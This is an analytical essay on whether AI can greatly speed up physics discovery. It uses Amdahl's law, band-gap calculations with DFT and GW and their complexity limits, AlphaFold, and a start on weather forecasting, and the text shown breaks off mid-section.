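# Can AI systems make major scientific discoveries quickly? The evidence from computational physics

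## The question, the claims and the terms

Computational physics uses computers to work out what known physical laws imply for a particular system, such as a crystal, a protein or the air over a continent. Physicists have worked this way since the 1940s, and they have long used neural networks to sift their data. In the 2020s general-purpose AI systems began to do parts of the research itself, including deriving formulas, writing simulation code and, in a few laboratories, running the instruments. Some AI developers now expect these systems to make discoveries within a few years that would otherwise have taken most of a century. Sceptics reply that progress in physics is limited mostly by calculations that need a lot of computing power, by slow experiments, and by the need for judgement that experienced people rarely write down.

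In this dispute, "AI" refers to quite different technologies. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to continue it. Current LLMs can also reason in writing, write code and call other software. An AI agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools such as a code interpreter, so it can carry out many steps by itself. A learned surrogate is a neural network trained on simulations or measurements to produce a simulation's results with less computation, and it usually can't do anything else. A surrogate's failure on an unusual storm is weak evidence about an agent that can write and run a weather simulation, but people on both sides conflate the two. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving the next AI systems, which then improve their own successors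 faster or better.

### Three kinds of work

"Discovery" can refer to at least three kinds of work: derivation, numerical computation and measurement. The study of planetary motion has examples of each. From Newton's law of gravitation one can derive, on paper, that a single planet moves round its star in an ellipse. No usable general formula exists for eight planets pulling on one another, so an astronomer who wants to know where they will be in a million years has to compute it numerically, step by step. Measurement was needed to show that Newton's law was slightly wrong, since neither the derivation nor the computation could have done so. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit turns a little faster than Newton's law allows, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for the excess. Finding out which law nature follows, or how the atoms of a compound are arranged,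 ultimately requires observation.

Derivation takes reasoning, and another person can check it line by line. Numerical computation takes processor time, and its accuracy is limited by the approximations used. Finding a law takes data, so someone has to build the instrument and wait for results. An AI system could therefore be superb at derivation without reducing the processor time a simulation needs or speeding up a particle accelerator's schedule.

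Somebody has to pose the question first. John Sous, a physicist at Yale, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard. But he told The News International in *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (October 2026) that interesting physics starts when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it, a process he called "very artistic".

### The Riemann hypothesis, and what counts as major

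The question became pressing in late 2026 because AI systems had suddenly become very good at derivation. In September, OpenAI claimed a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's LLM, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed.

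Alpöge released 17 million lines of code for Lean, software that checks every step of a proof written in its own language. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the result and listed their checks in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, since a flawless proof of a subtly different statement would not prove the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, some from third parties and in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof.

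As of early December 2026, the classical Riemann hypothesis has a formally verified proof that no human fully understands. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, called the announcement historic and the road to human understanding "arduous". The institute has not decided on the million-dollar prize it offers for the problem, and no journal has published a complete human-readable account, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude then went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

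This work needed no apparatus, and a machine could check immediately whether a step was valid. Physicists have only begun to write their arguments in code that a machine can check, and even a valid argument is not enough to establish a claim about nature.

A result can be new and correct without being major. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 papers on long-standing open problems in mathematics. Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reported that mathematicians who object to the release say the papers have given them no surprising ideas or new lines of inquiry. Their complaint suggests a test. A result is major if it leads other researchers to change what they do or believe, whether by dropping a theory, stopping work on a question it has settled, or taking up a new method or material. This test is demanding and slow, and it often can't yet be used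 to judge work that is only a few months old.

"Quickly" needs a number too, and the best-known forecast supplies one.

### What the two sides hold

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress the progress human biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. This tenfold speed-up of a whole field, from question to accepted answer, is a reasonable meaning for "quickly". The 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, by which Amodei means something like millions of copies of a system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields. The prediction covers biology and medicine, and he makes no such forecast for physics.

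He also rejects the idea that enough intelligence transforms everything at once. Amodei borrows from economics the notion of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input while the others stay fixed, and asks what holds research back once intelligence is plentiful. His list has five entries:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and machines run at their own pace;
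- missing data, for which his example is particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them;
- intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems that no intelligence can predict much further ahead;
- constraints from people, such as laws, clinical trials and habits;
- the laws of physics themselves.

This list already covers most of the sceptics' case. Unlike them, Amodei expects that intelligence will make it possible to get round many of these obstacles over time, for instance by designing experiments that need fewer rounds. They disagree, then, about how much of the delay is unavoidable, and the answer probably differs between fields.

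He also thinks recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more powerful AI, will probably happen but have a smaller effect than one might imagine, again because of diminishing returns to intelligence. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he gives no reason why AI progress should stall near the level of the best humans. The objection has some force, given that the laboratories want to automate research on AI itself. It is unclear whether the Riemann proof brings that automation closer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* said in November 2026 that the skill may carry over to the mathematical optimization that improves AI models, or may not reach far beyond mathematics and code.

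In *AI Needs Physics More Than Physics Needs AI*, the computational chemist Peter Coveney and the science writer Roger Highfield (2025) call AI's measurable impact "modest" outside a few successes. They grant that some of these are real breakthroughs, including protein structure prediction. Their best evidence about speed comes from drug discovery. They report that AI has saved several months there, and up to a year in some cases, but that no AI-discovered molecule had yet received full regulatory approval. This is the right kind of measure because it covers the whole process of developing a usable drug, not only the step where AI performs best.

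They attribute the shortfall to current AI being unreliable out of distribution (on inputs unlike its training data), giving no trustworthy error estimates, and having parameters that correspond to nothing physical. To remedy this, they propose building conservation laws and symmetries into the networks. One of their weaker arguments is that a 32-bit number can take only about four billion values, so many parameters in a network with trillions must be equal and are therefore redundant. But equal weights in different places in a network can have different effects, just as equal entries in a table can record different things. A larger problem is that much of their evidence concerns either surrogates or LLMs from 2025 and before, whereas an agent that runs an established simulation gets answers based on that simulation's physics. The article also predates the developments in mathematics in autumn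 2026, although none of those is a measured effect on physics or medicine, which is what they asked for.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram describes a different kind of limit. He distinguishes finding a system's rules from working out what they imply, and argues that the implications can stay out of reach even when the rules are simple and completely known. A physical system reaches a future state by going through every step in between, so a person or an AI could predict that state sooner only with a computation that skips steps. Under Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, the predictor's computations are at most as sophisticated as the system's own, so in general no such shortcut exists and one has to simulate the system. He calls this computational irreducibility.

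He illustrates it with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour step by step according to a fixed rule. After training on 32 million examples, a neural network with about 800,000 parameters could continue the simple stretches of the pattern correctly. On the complicated stretches it was often only vaguely right, and small errors then grew.

The network was tiny by current standards, and the principle is Wolfram's own conjecture, which nobody has proved for physical systems. Even if he is right, irreducibility limits people just as it limits machines, so it is a much stronger argument against ever finishing science, which was his question, than against speeding it up. He says that every irreducible system contains endless "pockets" of reducibility, where shortcuts exist, and that AI could help to find them. Physicists also seldom want every detail. They want averages such as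 a temperature or a drag coefficient, which can often be found with little computation. His argument doesn't settle whether today's simulations already use close to the minimum possible computation or whether better algorithms would need less, and for most systems nobody knows.

In *AI Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?* (The New York Times, November 2026), Kenneth Chang and Katrina Miller reported the view closest to that of working physicists. They wrote that LLMs already speed up research, but that in physics, unlike in mathematics, neither people nor AI can make significant breakthroughs by thought alone, because only observations and experiments can decide between theories that all fit the known facts.

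This seems right as a statement about finding laws, but it is easy to read too much into it. Le Verrier's measurement of Mercury's orbit went unexplained for 56 years because nobody had the right idea. An AI system with that idea in 1860 would first have had to invent a lot of mathematics. Particle physics today seems to be in the opposite position, with a surplus of ideas and scarce data. Nobody knows how many unexplained anomalies in existing data could be resolved just by thinking harder, and the number matters a good deal for how far thought alone could go.

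### The bottleneck bound

A short calculation ties these positions together. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster. The accelerated part now takes *s*/*k*, the rest still takes 1 − *s*, and so

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. In a 100-week project, calculation and coding might take 70 weeks (*s* = 0.7) and an experiment 30. If AI does the calculation and coding a hundred times faster (*k* = 100), that work takes 0.7 weeks, the experiment still takes 30, and the total speed-up is about 3.26. Making the AI another hundred times faster raises the speed-up only to about 3.33, which is roughly the limit however fast the AI gets.

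Amodei's tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to accelerate more than 90 per cent of the work, measured by the time it takes now. For the same reason, recursive self-improvement may do less for physics than its advocates hope. If it only raises *k*, further increases soon make little difference. It would have to increase *s* by making AI systems good at things they could not do before.

The share varies widely even within theoretical physics. Daniel Harlow of MIT told Understanding AI that most of the work in his corner of the field is "figuring out what to do", and that he is about 95 per cent done by the time he has a calculation to perform (*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, November 2026). Taken literally, that puts *s* at 0.05, so an infinitely fast calculator would make him about 5 per cent more productive. A colleague who spends most of the year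 on long calculations could gain much more from the same software.

The formula assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, which it won't. If calculation takes almost no time, physicists can replace some experiments with calculations, or run only the decisive one. Amodei's point about finding ways round obstacles amounts to a claim that 1 − *s* will shrink. It can also grow. Machines took about a day to check the Riemann proof, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who verified it on his own computer, told Eisenstadt and Metz for *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* (November 2026) that mathematicians have years ahead of them to dig into it.

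## Calculating a material's band gap

The bottleneck bound assumes that AI can speed up calculation. AI can write the code faster, but a simulation that needs a month of processor time may still need a month. In a 2023 post, a computational physicist who writes as titotal made this point using the band gap, a basic property of crystals. Physicists know the equation that determines it, but titotal argued that no existing method can take the structure of an arbitrary crystal and guarantee its band gap to within 1 per cent. titotal was arguing against scenarios in which an AI takes over the world with weapons it designed by calculation, but the physics is worth judging separately.

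### The equation and the size of its solution

An electron in an isolated atom can have only certain energies. When atoms come together in a crystal, these energies spread out into bands, and between two bands there may be a range of energies that no electron can have. The band gap is the width of this range between the highest filled band and the lowest empty one. Diamond's band gap is about 5.5 electronvolts (eV), more energy than a photon of visible light carries, which is why pure diamond is transparent. The gap also sets the colour of an LED and the part of sunlight that a solar cell can absorb.

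More exactly, the gap is the energy needed to take an electron out of one place in the crystal and add it somewhere far away. If *E*(*N*) is the lowest energy the crystal can have with *N* electrons, then

band gap = *E*(*N* + 1) + *E*(*N* − 1) − 2*E*(*N*).

These energies come from the Schrödinger equation, *H*Ψ = *E*Ψ. With the atomic nuclei held still, and in units that remove the physical constants,

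*H* = −½ Σᵢ ∇ᵢ² + Σᵢ *V*(**r**ᵢ) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ 1/|**r**ᵢ − **r**ⱼ|.

The three sums are the electrons' kinetic energy, their attraction to the nuclei, and the repulsion between every pair of electrons. Because of the repulsion, a physicist can't solve the equation for one electron at a time, and the wavefunction Ψ has to assign a number to every possible combination of all the electrons' positions.

On a grid with *K* points along each of three dimensions, one electron has *K*³ possible positions, so *N* electrons have *K*³ᴺ possible combinations of positions. The repeating unit of a salt crystal, one sodium and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. With only 10 points per dimension, describing its wavefunction takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

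titotal's figure of 10⁸⁴ numbers overstates the storage problem somewhat. Electrons are identical, and swapping two of them only changes the sign of Ψ, so most of the numbers repeat others apart from the sign. Counting each distinct number once, and allowing for the electrons' spin, leaves about 10⁶³, which is still too many to store. The post also wrongly gives titanium dioxide 1,000 electrons per unit cell, and hence 10³⁰⁰⁰ numbers. The unit cell of rutile, the most common form of titanium dioxide, has two titanium atoms with 22 electrons each and four oxygen atoms with 8 each, which makes 76 electrons and 10²²⁸ numbers. This mistake doesn't affect the argument.

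Writing down the complete solution in about the most wasteful way possible takes 10⁸⁴ numbers. That count doesn't establish how much computation the band gap needs, because the gap is a single number. Most of computational physics consists of finding ways to get such numbers without the complete solution.

### Density functional theory

The standard way is density functional theory (DFT). In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a system of electrons depends only on their density, meaning how much electron there is at each point in space. On the same coarse grid, the density takes 1,000 numbers where the wavefunction took 10⁸⁴. Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, write the result roughly as

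*E*₀ = minimum over all densities ρ of { ∫ *V*(**r**) ρ(**r**) d**r** + *F*[ρ] }.

Only *V*, the pull of the nuclei, differs from one material to the next. *F* is the universal functional, a rule that assigns to each density the lowest combined kinetic and repulsion energy that electrons with that density can have. Nobody has it in a form that a computer could use.

In 1965 Kohn and Lu Sham found a practical way to proceed, and most DFT programs still follow it:

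1. Guess the density.
2. Work out from it an effective potential, made up of the pull of the nuclei, the average repulsion of the electron cloud, and an "exchange–correlation" term for everything that the average leaves out.
3. Solve the Schrödinger equation for single, independent electrons in that potential, and fill the lowest energy levels.
4. Add these electrons up to get a new density, and repeat until it stops changing.

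The exchange–correlation term is the only part that needs an approximation. The simplest one is the local density approximation (LDA), which treats the electrons near each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density. Physicists have computed the energy of such a gas very accurately. But electrons in a real crystal bunch around the atoms, and LDA does badly on band gaps. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, found that it typically underestimates them by about 50 per cent. For scandium nitride, a semiconductor, LDA gives no gap.

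It would be natural to blame the approximation for all of this, and titotal's post more or less does. But a perfect exchange–correlation term would still leave an error. Physicists usually read the gap off step 3, as the distance between the highest filled level and the lowest empty one. Those levels belong to fictitious electrons that don't repel each other individually. The true gap depends on what happens when the crystal gains a real electron, and in the exact theory the effective potential then jumps by the same amount everywhere, although one more electron among 10²³ hardly changes the density. So

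true gap = Kohn–Sham gap + Δ,

where Δ is the size of the jump. Physicists call it the derivative discontinuity, because the energy has a kink, an abrupt change of slope, at every whole number of electrons. In LDA the potential changes smoothly with the density, which makes Δ zero. In the 1980s Rex Godby, Michael Schlüter and Lu Sham calculated that the missing jump accounts for most of LDA's error in silicon and a few similar crystals. Someone could therefore find a functional with excellent energies and densities and still read off the wrong gap. The way out is to compute *E*(*N* + 1) and *E*(*N* − 1) themselves, or to use a method designed for adding and removing electrons.

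### GW and what it costs

GW is such a method. It usually starts from the levels of a DFT calculation. The program works out how the other electrons in the crystal would shift to make room for an extra one, which weakens the repulsion it feels. The weakened repulsion is *W*. The program then combines *W* with *G*, the Green's function, which describes how an added electron or a missing one moves through the crystal. Their product, the self-energy Σ, replaces the exchange–correlation potential, and each level shifts accordingly:

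corrected level = DFT level + *Z* × ⟨Σ − exchange–correlation potential⟩.

The angle brackets denote an average over the region that the electron occupies, and *Z* corrects for Σ's dependence on the electron's energy. "One-shot" GW does this calculation once. Self-consistent GW feeds the corrected levels back in and repeats the calculation until they stop changing, so the answer no longer depends on the DFT calculation it started from.

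The time for an LDA calculation grows roughly as *N*³ and that for conventional GW as *N*⁴. titotal imagines a 128-core computer that takes one minute to run LDA on 100 valence electrons (the outer ones, which matter most for the gap). If the two methods differed only by the extra factor of *N*, GW would take 100 minutes. The rest follows by arithmetic:

| Valence electrons | LDA, *N*³ | Conventional GW, *N*⁴ | GW with *N*³ scaling |
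|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years | 69 days |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years | 190 years |

The starting ratio of 100 is only an illustration, as the post acknowledges, because it ignores the constant factors in real programs. The last column is not in the post. It shows a 2016 version of GW, one of those Großmann and colleagues cite, whose computing time grows as *N*³. The column is based on the generous assumption that this version is no slower than conventional GW at 100 electrons.

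I would not put much weight on any single entry, and the comparison between columns matters more.

When computing time grows as *N*⁴, where *N* is the number of electrons, a computer ten times faster can handle a crystal with only 1.8 times as many electrons in the same time. A better algorithm can cut the calculation time for 1,000 electrons from two years to ten weeks. Finding such an algorithm is a matter of derivation, the kind of work at which AI systems improved most in 2026.

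### How accurate the methods are

To judge accuracy, titotal relied on a 2006 figure in which a self-consistent version of GW missed the measured gap by 8 per cent for diamond, 7 per cent for calcium oxide and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. Großmann and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2025, comparing two of the best density functionals with four versions of GW on a published set of 472 non-magnetic materials with measured gaps. The most advanced version also accounts for the attraction between an excited electron and the hole it leaves behind. It needed so much memory and time that they limited it to crystals with at most six atoms per unit cell and got results for 101 materials. The whole project took several million processor-hours.

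On the 94 materials that every method could handle, the advanced GW was off by 0.30 eV on average, against 0.58 and 0.82 eV for the two density functionals. Its median error over all its materials was 7 per cent. Individual results vary a lot:

| Material | Advanced GW (eV) | Measured (eV) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 5.64 | 5.5 | +3% |
| Beryllium selenide | 3.98 | 3.8 ± 0.2 | +5% |
| Copper chloride | 2.84 | 3.4 | −16% |
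| Scandium nitride | 1.29 | 1.1 ± 0.1 | +17% |
| Lead telluride | 0.34 | 0.19 | +79% |

The lead telluride figure already includes spin–orbit coupling, a relativistic effect that is strong in heavy atoms. Without it, the calculated gap is 0.89 eV. Versions of GW that need less computation can be much less accurate for particular materials. One-shot GW gives silver fluoride a gap of 0.91 eV, compared with a measured 2.8 ± 0.3 eV, because LDA, the starting point, wrongly predicts that the crystal is a metal, and one round of corrections isn't enough to make up for that error.

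The calculated band gap for diamond is close to the measured one partly by luck. The calculation holds the nuclei still, but real atoms vibrate even at absolute zero, which lowers diamond's gap by about 0.4 eV. That is 7 per cent of the gap, too much to ignore when aiming for 1 per cent, and titotal's post doesn't mention it. Subtracting it from the calculated 5.64 eV gives 5.24 eV, about 5 per cent too low. Großmann and colleagues explain that their method tends to make gaps too small and that, in diamond, leaving out the vibrations happens to offset this. Correcting only one of these errors would make the result less accurate.

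The measurements also have problems. The original data set gave beryllium selenide a gap of 5.5 eV, while the calculated value was 3.98. Großmann and colleagues traced the discrepancy to an experiment that had probably measured a different, larger energy difference in the same crystal, and a later X-ray study had found 3.8. For scandium nitride, older experiments gave about 0.9 eV and a newer one, presumably on a cleaner sample, gave 1.1 with an uncertainty of 0.1. That uncertainty is about 9 per cent, which is too large to confirm that a calculation is accurate to 1 per cent. The calculations couldn't reliably achieve that accuracy either, because their numerical settings alone leave an uncertainty of up to about 0.1 eV, which is more than 1 per cent of any gap below 10 eV.

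So titotal's factual claim holds up well. The claim is about an ideal crystal. As the post points out, a real lump of silicon has impurities, a temperature and perhaps disordered regions, and someone has to find out about these before a calculation can predict its band gap.

### What the hardness theorems prove

Current methods fail the test, but this doesn't show that every possible method must fail. Computer scientists have proved theorems that seem to come close to showing that they all must.

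Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows as a power of its size, such as *N*³, and intractable if the time grows exponentially. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one is hard. QMA is the corresponding class for quantum computers. A problem is NP-hard or QMA-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in that class. Almost all computer scientists believe no such methods exist, though nobody has proved it.

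Schuch and Verstraete (2009) proved that computing the universal functional *F* is QMA-hard. They used the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the sites of a square grid and repel each other when two share a site, and added a magnetic field whose strength and direction can vary from site to site. They showed that any problem in QMA can be encoded in the choice of fields, so that the model's lowest energy gives the answer. The model is a special case of electrons in a suitable potential, so a fast way to compute *F* would also be a fast way to find that energy and solve the encoded problem. There is therefore almost certainly no formula for *F* that works for every system and can be computed efficiently, even on a quantum computer.

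The proof has two limits. It concerns an accuracy that gets stricter as the number of electrons grows, and Schuch and Verstraete say that a much lower accuracy, such as a constant one, will typically do in practice. The hard cases also depend on magnetic fields tuned site by site, which ordinary crystals don't have. In *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete*, O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues (2021) proved that finding the lowest energy is still QMA-hard without the magnetic field, for a fixed number of electrons restricted to a fixed set of orbitals (the one-electron shapes from which a program builds the wavefunction). But they encoded the hard problem in the choice of orbitals, so their worst cases needn't resemble crystals that researchers want to study.

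Another theorem shows that this kind of hardness may matter little in practice. Whitfield, Schuch and Verstraete (2013) proved in *The computational complexity of density functional theory* that DFT remains NP-complete, and so NP-hard, in the worst case even with an approximate potential. Yet DFT is the method that takes one minute in titotal's example, and physicists run it every day because the crystals they care about are rarely close to the worst case.

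The other well-known result concerns quantum Monte Carlo, a family of methods that avoids storing the wavefunction by sampling configurations at random and averaging over them. For electrons, some configurations count with a negative weight, and the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. In 2005 Troyer and Wiese, in *Computational complexity and fundamental limitations to fermionic quantum Monte Carlo simulations*, set out how bad this gets. With *M* samples, the relative error grows as

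e^(β*N*Δ*f*) / √*M*,

where β is the inverse of the temperature and Δ*f* measures how much the minus signs change the system's free energy per particle. If the exponent is 10, an error of 1 per cent takes about 5 × 10¹² samples. Doubling the number of electrons doubles the exponent, and the same error then takes about 2 × 10²¹.

Physicists call this the sign problem. Troyer and Wiese defined a solution as an algorithm that computes the averages in polynomial time whenever the same system without the minus signs is easy. They proved that a general solution would solve an NP-complete problem about spin glasses, which are magnets with randomly mixed couplings. A general solution therefore almost certainly doesn't exist. They add that solutions for restricted classes of systems remain possible and already exist for some models.

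Nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which systems are hard. *On the Fermion Sign Problem in Imaginary-Time Projection Continuum Quantum Monte Carlo* (2016) notes that some many-electron systems are not NP-hard and that finding a general criterion for recognising the hard ones is an open problem. *Electronic structure quantum Monte Carlo* (2010) suggests that it is more useful to ask how the computing time grows if one accepts a fixed error of, say, 0.1 or 0.01 eV. The theorems leave that question open for diamond and nearly every other material in the benchmark.

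### The replies to titotal

Several readers made this objection under the post. One pointed out that hardness results describe whole classes of problems as the problems get larger, and that a particular case may still be easy, perhaps because it has some regularity that a specialised algorithm can exploit. Another, a former experimentalist, asked whether human theorists were near the limit for diamond, and whether physicists would still be using GW after another century of work. This reader argued that a theorist who cared only about diamond could try methods that don't work in general, and added that a chess player doesn't have to play perfectly to beat you. Others cited AlphaFold's success with proteins, which is discussed in the next section.

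In the post, titotal had anticipated the argument that a smarter system would find better approximations, and asked how anyone could be sure of that without having studied the subject. There is some mathematical limit to the accuracy that any method can reach in a given time. In the comments, titotal accepted that machine learning could bring "clever, modest improvements" but didn't expect them to change the overall picture. titotal also warned against assuming that success on one problem will carry over to another.

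The warning is fair, but the argument about a limit is weaker than it sounds. A limit surely exists, but nobody knows where it is, and someone who claims that present methods are close to it has as much to prove as someone who claims they aren't. Since 2006, theorists have found more accurate versions of GW and versions that need less computation, which suggests that methods weren't close to the limit then. titotal's *AI is not taking over material science (for now)* reports that, at a conference titotal attended around 2025, one group presented a functional with an average band-gap error of only 0.07 eV. The group used no machine learning. The functional may work less well on materials it wasn't tested on, but an error that small would have looked out of reach to anyone extrapolating from LDA.

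The two sides are also partly answering different questions. titotal asked for a guarantee that covers every crystal, which is close to asking about the worst case. A scientist who wants a semiconductor with a gap of 1.5 eV can choose among many candidates and avoid those that are hard to calculate. If the crystal already exists, measuring its gap is usually fairly easy. titotal also says a rough answer is good enough for a first pass through thousands of candidates. But scientists can't avoid the hard calculations when the
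materials that interest them are the hard ones. High-temperature superconductors are the usual example, because their electrons interact so strongly that the standard approximations fail.

On balance, titotal has shown that knowing the equations isn't enough to get the answers, and that intelligence can't simply replace processor time. The stronger conclusion, that much better approximations are unlikely, rests mostly on the opinion of people in the field. Their opinion is some evidence, but most of them formed it before AI systems could do research-level mathematics.

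### What machine learning has changed

Machine learning was already common in the field when titotal went to that conference, where about a quarter of the talks and posters were about it. LLMs came up only in two offhand jokes, although most people in titotal's office used them for basic coding. These observations are useful evidence of how the field used AI in 2025, but they are a poor guide to its use in late 2026.

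One approach is to train a neural network to approximate the exchange–correlation term. DeepMind published such a functional, DM21, in *Science* in 2021. titotal describes a later independent test on transition-metal compounds in which about 30 per cent of the calculations never converged. A colleague of titotal's who works on the problem attributed the failures to the network's irregular output. The procedure in steps 1 to 4 searches for a minimum, and irregularities can keep it from finding one.

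Microsoft's Skala, from 2025, is a more promising attempt. Its developers trained a neural network on many very accurate molecular energies. For the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, they reported typical errors of about 0.04 eV, using about as much computation as ordinary functionals. Many in the field had doubted that machine learning could produce such a gain in accuracy. But the result is for molecules, and accurate energies don't guarantee accurate band gaps in crystals, because of the derivative discontinuity.

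Neural-network wavefunctions are approximate solutions to the original equation. A network takes the positions of all the electrons and returns the value of Ψ, and a training program adjusts the network to make the energy as low as possible. Training needs no data from experiments or other simulations, because in quantum mechanics no wavefunction can have an energy below the true minimum, so a lower energy is always a better estimate. The network has far fewer parameters than the 10⁸⁴ numbers on the grid, so the method assumes that the wavefunctions found in nature are much simpler than arbitrary ones. This assumption has held for small systems.

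titotal puts the practical limit at around 50 atoms, with the caveat of not having looked into it closely. Band gaps are also an awkward target. The total energy of the 28 electrons in a unit of salt is about −17,000 eV, and 1 per cent of salt's gap is less than 0.1 eV. Unless the errors in *E*(*N* + 1), *E*(*N*) and *E*(*N* − 1) largely cancel, each energy has to be right to a few parts per million.

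Machine learning has had its largest practical effect on a different task, approximating the forces between atoms. Models trained on DFT calculations to do this can simulate the atoms' movements for much longer than DFT can. Studies that once needed a supercomputer can now run on a laptop, according to a review that titotal quotes. All three professors on the conference's AI panel named these models as a promising use of AI.

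Such a surrogate can be no more accurate than the calculations it learned from. A network trained perfectly on LDA band gaps would wrongly predict that scandium nitride has no gap. Großmann and colleagues describe growing concern about this problem, and recommend training first on plentiful DFT data and then retraining on a small set of better GW results. But GW results are slow to produce. A calculation for one copper–lanthanum oxide took almost 20 days on 64 processor cores and used about 700 gigabytes of memory, even with deliberately reduced settings. It gave a gap of 4.36 eV, while the experiment had found 2.34 eV. Großmann and colleagues suspect that the experiment had measured something else.

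## Predicting protein structures and weather

Neural networks trained on past results have overtaken physics-based simulations at predicting protein structures and weather. For decades, progress on both problems had seemed to require more processor time. They are the two strongest cases against the view that a problem stays hard because its equations take a long time to solve.

### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

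A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred long, built from 20 types. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the amino acid sequence from DNA is cheap, but finding the shape by experiment takes months to years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 100,000 proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known sequences.

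The direct way to calculate the shape is to simulate the folding. A program calculates the force on every atom of the protein and the surrounding water, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. Because atoms vibrate so fast, each step can cover only about two millionths of a nanosecond. A protein that folds in a millisecond therefore needs about 500 billion steps, each involving tens of thousands of atoms, and many proteins fold more slowly. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of twelve small, fast proteins on a supercomputer built for the purpose. Larger proteins take longer to simulate, and errors in the calculated forces are also a problem. A folded protein is only slightly more stable than an unfolded one, so small errors can favour the wrong shape. According to *Starting at Go*, a history of the problem, researchers began turning from pure physics to statistics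 borrowed from biology around 2010.

The statistics come from evolution. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein. A mutation in one may spoil the fit, and a second mutation in the other may restore it. When biologists line up versions of the same protein from thousands of species, positions that tend to change together are probably neighbours in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

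AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind built in 2020, uses these comparisons as its main input:

1. A search program collects related sequences and lines them up. It can also supply known structures of related proteins.
2. The network keeps two tables, one for the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Over 48 rounds it uses each table to update the other. Part of the update works on triangles, because the distance from A to C can't be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.
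3. A second part of the network treats each amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece and works out its position and orientation from the pair table.
4. The result goes back in at the start several times. The final output is a set of coordinates, with an estimate of reliability for each amino acid.

None of these steps simulates folding. A physical model of the forces comes in only at the end, to fix implausible bonds, and Jumper and colleagues found that this doesn't make the structure more accurate.

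According to DeepMind's 2020 announcement, the training set contained about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that holds several structures for some proteins. To get more training data, the developers had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the predictions it scored as reliable, and trained a new network on these and the archive's structures.

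AlphaFold was tested in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years. The organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that entrants typically have three weeks to reply and that the targets are harder than average. AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. AlphaFold's median error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains that became public after its training data ended and had no close relative in that data.

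Jumper and colleagues reported that AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 related sequences. The network also returns a single shape, whereas many proteins work by moving between several. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested AlphaFold on proteins that switch between two different folds. It found the second fold in one of seven confirmed cases outside the training data, after some 280,000 attempts.

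Mutations are another weakness. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3, a later version that also predicts how small molecules attach to proteins. They altered the amino acids lining a binding pocket so that the molecule should no longer bind, but the program still tended to place it there. A simulation of the forces would be unlikely to make that mistake. AlphaFold 3 seems to have relied on what it had learned about where such molecules usually go.

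### Two ways to forecast the weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs what many meteorologists regard as the best physics-based forecast. It starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which combines millions of observations with the previous short forecast. The program divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the equations for air movement, heat and moisture to calculate how each cell will change over the next few minutes. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a cell. The program repeats this step until it reaches day 10 or 15. Small errors in the starting state grow, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points.

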